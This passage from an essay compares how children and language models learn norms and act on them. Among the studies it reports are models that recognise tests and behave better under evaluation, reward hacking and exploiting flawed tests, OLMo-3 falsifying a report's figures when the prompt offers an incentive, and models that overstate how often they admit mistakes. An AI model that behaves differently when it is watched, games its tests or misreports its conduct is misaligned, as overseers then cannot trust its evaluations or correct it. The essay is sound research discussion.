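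Models can also act on their stated preferences between tasks. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks, then chose between pairs of tasks in separate sessions and carried out their choice. When a model chose the same task twice, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the alternative. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) similarly reports that models' stated preferences between topics often predicted choices that meant giving something up in a virtual environment.

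These successes involve a definite preference and a choice that closely resembles the question. Asking a model whether it values honesty is much less like asking it to fill in Dana's report. Even when the question and the choice match closely, a model's answer may not predict its behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' ratings of specific statements with their behaviour in scenarios based on the same statements, and found the relationship inconsistent and sometimes negative.

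### Gaps that come from the test

The same model can look consistent or inconsistent depending on how researchers score its answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values twice for each of 24 models, once by what the model said about them and once by what it chose in dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose one value every time, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers left those answers out, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

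The low figure seems to come partly from forcing the model to choose between values it didn't clearly rank. But when the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few definite choices remained. An earlier study, *Alignment Revisited* (2025), excluded Claude from its analysis of the gap because Claude kept giving neutral answers.

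The wording of a prompt matters more for questionnaires than for choices. In the study by Huang and colleagues, rewording the prompts changed questionnaire scores by 9.3% on average, compared with 2.5% for choices in the Reddit situations. Formatting can also reverse a result. Reblitz-Richardson found that, without an incentive, and when the prompt lacked the chat format used in its training, OLMo-3 seemed more cautious when acting than when judging. With the correct format, it was less cautious when acting than when judging.

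Giving a model a role can also affect its answers. Huang and colleagues asked four models either to pick the option that best expressed a value or to answer as someone who held that value. The models were less accurate when playing the role, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9 percentage points on average. The drop is too small to explain a large gap between stated values and choices, but a study that compares a direct question with a role-played choice should account for it.

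The gap in Llama 3.1 and OLMo-3 is less likely to be an artefact, because the twins had the same roles and options and differed only in the incentive. It is also much smaller than the gaps in the questionnaire studies, which suggests that much of what those studies measured was not a failure to act on a judgement.

### When a model can tell it is being tested

Researchers usually have to rely on tests to measure both the values a model states and how it acts, and models can often recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes evidence that leading models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, but the size and direction of the change vary.

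*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which reasoning about being tested made models behave more safely, and others in which it had little effect. Fine-tuning a model on documents that describe how safety tests work can improve its scores on such tests even when nothing it writes shows awareness of being tested, so researchers can't rely on a model to mention the test.

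A simple calculation shows how this can make a model look sincere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of real cases but only 2% of the tests it recognises, and that it recognises 80% of tests. In testing, it will misbehave in

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

of cases. If it had answered that it misbehaves about 5% of the time, its self-description would look accurate, although its users would see four times as much misconduct as it had reported. These figures are invented, but they show why agreement between words and deeds in a test is weak evidence of sincerity.

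A gap between a model's stated values and its behaviour can also arise because the model recognises some tests and not others. A questionnaire is usually easy to recognise as a test, but a realistic task may not be. If a model gives its best answers only when it recognises a test, its behaviour will fall short of its stated values on a realistic task but match them on an obviously artificial one. A small gap is therefore not a good reason to trust the model's answers, though a large one is still a reason to distrust them.

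Psychologists can leave the room and film a child with a hidden camera. A model may recognise a test from its content, so researchers would need a test it can't distinguish from real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

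### Do models and children break rules for the same reasons?

Temptation, the weight children give a rule, poor self-prediction and the presence of an audience may all help explain why children don't always act on the values they state. Language models produce similar results, but the evidence for similar causes is stronger for some of these factors than for others.

**Temptation.** Removing the bonus and the threat to Dana's job made OLMo-3 less likely to falsify the figure. This is evidence that an incentive in a prompt can make a model act against its own judgement, but it doesn't show that the model wanted the reward. Reblitz-Richardson suggests a simpler explanation, which is that fine-tuning teaches a model to pursue whatever goal the prompt gives it, and that a model only asked to judge Dana's choice hasn't been given her goal.

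Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether outcomes that models prefer can motivate them. Seven models chose between outcomes such as different government policies, and their choices were consistent enough that the researchers could use some to predict 94% of the others. The researchers then promised that a sponsor would bring about one of these outcomes if the model's essay or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, no different from chance. Urging the models to do well, however, improved their work in most cases.

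A child who wants more stickers has a reason to keep them even if nobody has told her to get stickers. Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that the models' preferences worked this way. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), when models answered questions about their preferences, they were most consistently wrong about how much money they would earn for themselves in games. That could look like temptation, but a model may also try to earn money because that is usually the point of such a game.

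Some evidence suggests that a rule affects a model's choice more when the prompt draws attention to it. In OLMo-3, adding one sentence that named the rule at stake had about a third of the effect that reasoning had. Naming the rule directly affected the model's conduct, so explaining that conduct by the weight given to the rule isn't circular.

A general reminder of a model's values seems to help less. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its instructions before the dilemmas. This made many models' choices match their rankings less well, and it did so consistently for Claude models. The ranking doesn't identify which value is at stake in a dilemma, whereas the sentence given to OLMo-3 did. Neither result shows that models weigh rules against desires, as children may.

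**Self-prediction.** In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed. Across nine tests, the predictions were almost unrelated to what the models did (r = 0.04). Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behavior just as well (0.28). The models seem to have been describing a typical AI assistant rather than themselves. Larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behavior.

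The models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points on average. In *AgentHabit* (2026), models said in 96.4% of cases that they typically admit their mistakes explicitly, but they did so in only 22.9% of observed cases. Some errors are unflattering, though. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found that models often described themselves as more prone to acting rashly on their emotions than they were in practice.

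The young children in Boston, by contrast, predicted their own selfishness correctly. The models are more like the older children who said they would confess and then lied about peeking. Those children may have known what they would do, though, while the models seem to lack specific knowledge of their own habits. Poor self-prediction can explain why a model describes itself wrongly, but not why OLMo-3 falsified Dana's report, because the question there was what Dana should do, not what the model would do.

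**Audience.** Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and the model Anthropic trained to seek rewards misbehaved mainly when there was a grader to satisfy. This is evidence that apparent observation or grading can change a model's behaviour, as an audience changes how generously five-year-olds share. Models needn't care about their reputation for this to happen, since training may have rewarded certain responses to prompts that look like tests.

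Being watched also doesn't explain every gap between a model's judgement and its action. When Reblitz-Richardson told OLMo-3 that the scenarios were part of an internal safety evaluation, it had no detectable effect on how much the incentive widened the gap.

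## Where does the comparison with children fail?

Comparing children with language models is useful when results from one help predict the other. Only some of the differences between them change what researchers should expect. For example, knowing that a model has no body doesn't by itself tell us how it will apply a rule to a new case.

### Corrections from people who matter

A toddler learns rules from people who feed and comfort her, and the same correction can affect her differently depending on who gives it. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss depends only on the text of the examples, so a model learns the same thing from identical examples no matter who wrote them. A change of teacher should therefore affect what the model learns only if something in the text identifies the teacher.

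Trainers also choose what the model sees, while parents reveal a lot by accident. A four-year-old who hears an adult praise sharing may later catch that adult keeping all the sweets. A model fine-tuned only on what the adult said would get no such evidence that the adult didn't mean it.

Models have learned to exploit flawed tests when training rewarded them for it, even though they were instructed not to. But this training is more like an adult who pays a child to break a rule than one who breaks the rule himself, so the result doesn't show that children will ignore what a hypocrite tells them.

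### Choosing whom to learn from

A child can watch one adult and ignore another, test a rule by breaking it, or ask why it exists, whereas supervised fine-tuning gives a model a fixed set of examples. Reinforcement learning lets the model try its own responses, but trainers still choose the tasks and the scoring.

Choosing what to investigate can make a large difference to learning, at least for adults. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked 306 adults to work out which of four objects switched on a machine. When the machine needed a combination of objects, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched somebody else's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead, and only 12% succeeded.

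If children learn norms in a similar way, a child who asks "why can't I?" should learn more from the answer than one who hears it unprompted. A model fine-tuned on a transcript of that conversation would not get the same advantage, because the child asked the question to resolve their own uncertainty, not the model's.

Fine-tuning can still teach a model to favour some sources. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on statements that gave famous people code names. A random string marked the source of each statement. Statements with one string always agreed with the rest of the training data, and statements with another never did. When they then trained the model on new statements, it learned more from those with the reliable string.

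The effect was small, and in one test the model learned even better from statements marked with a string it had never seen before. The trainers had also supplied all the evidence about which source was reliable, whereas a child can look for such evidence herself and seek out a better teacher.

Models that work as agents can ask questions too, but experiments don't always let them. In the discussions that Wynn and colleagues set up, the newcomer couldn't ask which rule it had broken, and the researchers decided how often it watched instead of taking part. Some of its indiscriminate copying may therefore come from the experiment's design.

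### Enforcing a rule before explaining it

Infants of 18 months correct a puppet that doesn't do what "we" do, long before they can explain a rule well. A language model is pretrained on text containing millions of stated rules before anyone fine-tunes it to behave in a particular way. Researchers should therefore expect children to show more understanding in what they do than in what they say, and models to show the opposite.

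Models are good at describing familiar norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 555 combinations of a behaviour and a place, such as laughing at a job interview. Americans had rated how appropriate each was from 0 to 9, and the models predicted the average rating. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any of the 555 participants, and GPT-5 came closer than 97.8% of them.

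The comparison favours the models because the researchers asked them to predict the average rating but asked people for their own opinions. The models also made some odd mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.7 for reading in church, but people rated it 6.4, perhaps because people were thinking of prayer books.

A four-year-old would surely do worse on this questionnaire. But in the simulated cafés and shops of *NormGym*, even the best model often failed to finish its errands without breaking an unfamiliar rule. Together, the two studies suggest that an interview, which may underestimate a young child's grasp of norms, could overestimate a model's. They don't prove that any one model can state rules it can't follow, because they used different models and different kinds of norm.

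Children who learn a game also tend to correct others who play it wrong. Fine-tuning a model to follow a rule does not directly train it to object when someone else breaks the rule. To test whether it objects anyway, researchers could fine-tune a model to follow an invented rule, then have it work with an agent that breaks the rule.

### Who gets the reward

A child who keeps four stickers has four stickers. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a reward *r* for response *y* to prompt *x* changes the model's parameters by

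Δ*θ* = *α* · *r* · ∇_*θ* log P_*θ*(*y* | *x*)

Here *α* is a small number that sets the step size, and the last term is the direction that makes the response more probable. The reward only affects how far the parameters move, and the model does not keep it afterwards.

Children and language models should respond differently when rewards stop. Toddlers who had received cubes for helping helped less once the adult stopped offering the cubes. After developers finish training a model, its parameters no longer change, so the absence of rewards can't gradually make it less helpful.

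Stakes probably also affect children and models differently. A child may become more selfish as soon as sharing means giving up more. A larger reward in training changes a model only through later updates, and a reward described in a prompt can affect it only as text. The bonus in Dana's story made OLMo-3 more likely to falsify the hospital's figures, although the model would never receive any money. We therefore can't use experiments on how much children will give up to be fair to predict how models will respond to incentives in a prompt.

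### One child and many characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They compare inoculation prompting to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising her for playing a bully in a school play. The comparison explains why a request for bad code can stop a model from learning to be malicious. But the child remains the same person after the play, with the same friends and memories, whereas Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully the Assistant's character explains what a model does.

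Their account predicts that descriptions of a character can change a model's behaviour. In an experiment they cite, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although that training had included no examples of it doing so. A child who hears a story about someone else learns about that person, but a story in a model's training can also shape how the model itself behaves when it takes on the role.

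Roles also affect how researchers should test whether a learner has internalised a rule. They can average many observations of a child to see how she usually behaves, but an average for a model may describe only its default character. *The Assistant Axis* identifies a pattern of internal activity that tracks how far a model is from this default, and reports that moving away from the default predicts harmful or bizarre behaviour. Researchers therefore need to test a model in several roles before concluding that it has internalised a rule.

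Children are inconsistent too, as Hartshorne and May's tests of honesty showed. But a child who promises to tell the truth can remember her promise in another room the next day, while a model's promise should have no effect in a new conversation unless a memory system carries it over.

### Can models discover anything?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks the gap between children and models is deeper than these differences suggest. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, argue that language models are best seen as cultural technologies, like writing or libraries, which help people pass on what others already know. Discovery requires contact with the world and a willingness to revise beliefs that turn out to be wrong, whereas passing on knowledge requires only faithful copying.

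In a study of everyday tools, children and adults had to solve problems such as holding a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve. For that problem, they could choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time, and adults 96%. Language models available then were almost as good as people at saying which objects go together, but much worse at choosing the useful object.

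Those models also did poorly on the "blicket detector", a machine that lights up for certain blocks or combinations of blocks. Four-year-olds figured out how the machine worked by playing with it. The models couldn't, even when given descriptions of the results of the children's tests.

Some later models do much better. Samiei and colleagues let six models choose their own tests on a similar machine. The table shows how often adults and four of the models identified both the right objects and the right rule.

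| | Machine needs a combination | Any one right object is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who ran their own tests | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

All of these models are older than today's leading ones, and GPT-5 already did better than the average adult, so puzzles like this are no longer good evidence that language models can't discover causes. But GPT-5 may have learned how to solve them from published research. In 2023, some models even cited papers by Gopnik's team as the source of their answers.

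The study also didn't include children, who may approach the puzzle differently. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models had trouble with combinations, as adults often do, whereas young children explore with less bias.

Training on rewards can also lead to discoveries. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) gives the example of a famous move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, learned by playing against itself. The program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Reward hacking is a less welcome kind of discovery, in which a model finds a flaw in a test without being shown the flaw. Gopnik's argument therefore applies better to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning than to reinforcement learning.

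Gopnik still makes the argument, and published an essay in July 2026 called *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*. At an event supported by the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik said that a system would be more like a two-year-old if it explored the external world by itself and changed its views because of what it found. GPT-5 did something like this with a simulated machine, but what it found did not change its parameters.

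### How much of this matters for norms?

People pass on most norms to each other, so by Gopnik's distinction between imitation and discovery, a technology that imitates well should be good at learning them. The models' success at predicting how Americans rate everyday behaviour is consistent with this. Discovery matters more when a newcomer has to find out what an unfamiliar group enforces, and the models in *NormGym* did much worse at that. The gap between children and models may therefore be small for widely described norms and large for local ones.

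Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, see a closer resemblance between people and language models. They propose that people choose how to act much as a language model continues a text, by completing the pattern of what someone like them does in a situation like this. In their theory, people follow explicit norms by keeping them in mind, much as a model follows a rule in its prompt. People store implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone, in long-term memory through experience.

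The theory explains why norms vary with context and why people usually follow them without thinking, and it doesn't need to assume that people maximise a reward. But it does assume that people have something like a language model in their heads, so its similarity to language models isn't independent evidence for that assumption. Leibo and colleagues' main argument for the theory is that it is simpler than theories based on rational choice. They also start with adults who already know their culture, and acknowledge that they have less to say about how children acquire it.

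Heyes's account of early learning more strongly suggests that the gap between young children and models is narrow. If toddlers' first norm-like behaviour comes from reward and familiarity, some of the same computation could produce it in models. But if children protest because they understand shared intentions, as Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy argue, similar behaviour in a model would tell us little about how children learn.

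### Training a model on caregivers' reactions

Researchers can test parts of the comparison by training a model on the kinds of feedback children receive. Children receive many kinds at once, and it would be unethical to give a child only one kind for years. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) applies this training to small language models, but it studies grammar and so provides no direct evidence about norms.

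Researchers pretrained language models on transcripts of adults talking to children. They then used recorded conversations to train separate reward models, each to predict one kind of adult reaction to a child's speech. Finally, they fine-tuned copies of the language models with these rewards. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in the probability that a generated sentence was grammatical.

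| What the reward favoured | After pretraining on 1 million words | After pretraining on 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Adult reuses the child's sentence structure ("I eat", "Mommy eats too") | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Adult doesn't need to ask "what?" | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Adult acknowledges the remark ("okay") | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Adult responds warmly ("that's amazing!") | −3.8 | −3.1 |
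| Adult stays close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Rewarding replies that stay close to the child's meaning may have backfired because adults often reply this way when they rephrase a child's mistake. The reward would then have encouraged the mistakes. Something similar could happen with norms if adults pay most attention to children who are misbehaving.

None of the caregiver rewards reliably helped the models prefer the correct sentence in pairs that differed only slightly. An artificial reward aimed directly at grammatical errors did help, so the method could have produced this improvement. The caregiver rewards changed what the models said without clearly teaching them more general rules of grammar. For norms, too, researchers would need to test models on new cases as well as on the behaviour they had rewarded.

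A similar experiment could use two copies of a model, rewarding one according to how adults explain a victim's distress and the other according to how they give orders. Researchers could then ask each copy whether hitting would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it. This would test whether the two kinds of feedback contain enough information to distinguish moral rules from conventions, but it couldn't show how a child's attachment to the adult affects what she learns.

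### How close are the matches?

In the table, a strong match means children and models may be doing the same kind of computation. A moderate match means their results are similar but the causes differ, and a weak match is mostly a metaphor.

| What children do | Nearest counterpart in fine-tuning | Match | Difference that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat what adults reward | Reinforcement learning | Strong, if Heyes is right | The child gets something; the model's reward only changes its parameters |
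| Discount accidents and pretence | Inoculation prompting | Fairly strong | The child recognises that the act doesn't count; the model need not |
| Copy useless steps | Copying incidental features of the examples | Moderate | The child could skip the steps; training penalises the model for leaving them out |
| Learn from reasons | Training on responses that include explanations | Moderate | The child can ask why and may reject the answer |
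| Behave better for an audience | Reward-seeking | Moderate | The child may care what particular people think |
| Decide whom to trust | Learning more from text marked as reliable | Moderate, but the effect is small | The child can look for a better teacher |
| Weigh words against deeds | Rewarding what the instructions forbid | Weak | The child can conclude that the speaker is insincere |
| Infer a rule from one action | Broad changes after narrow training | Weak | The child expects others to follow the rule; the model's own character changes |
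| Lose interest when rewards end | No clear counterpart | None | A model's parameters stay fixed once training ends |
| Separate moral rules from conventions | Training on moral judgements | Unclear | The child sees victims' distress; the model has read people's judgements before fine-tuning |
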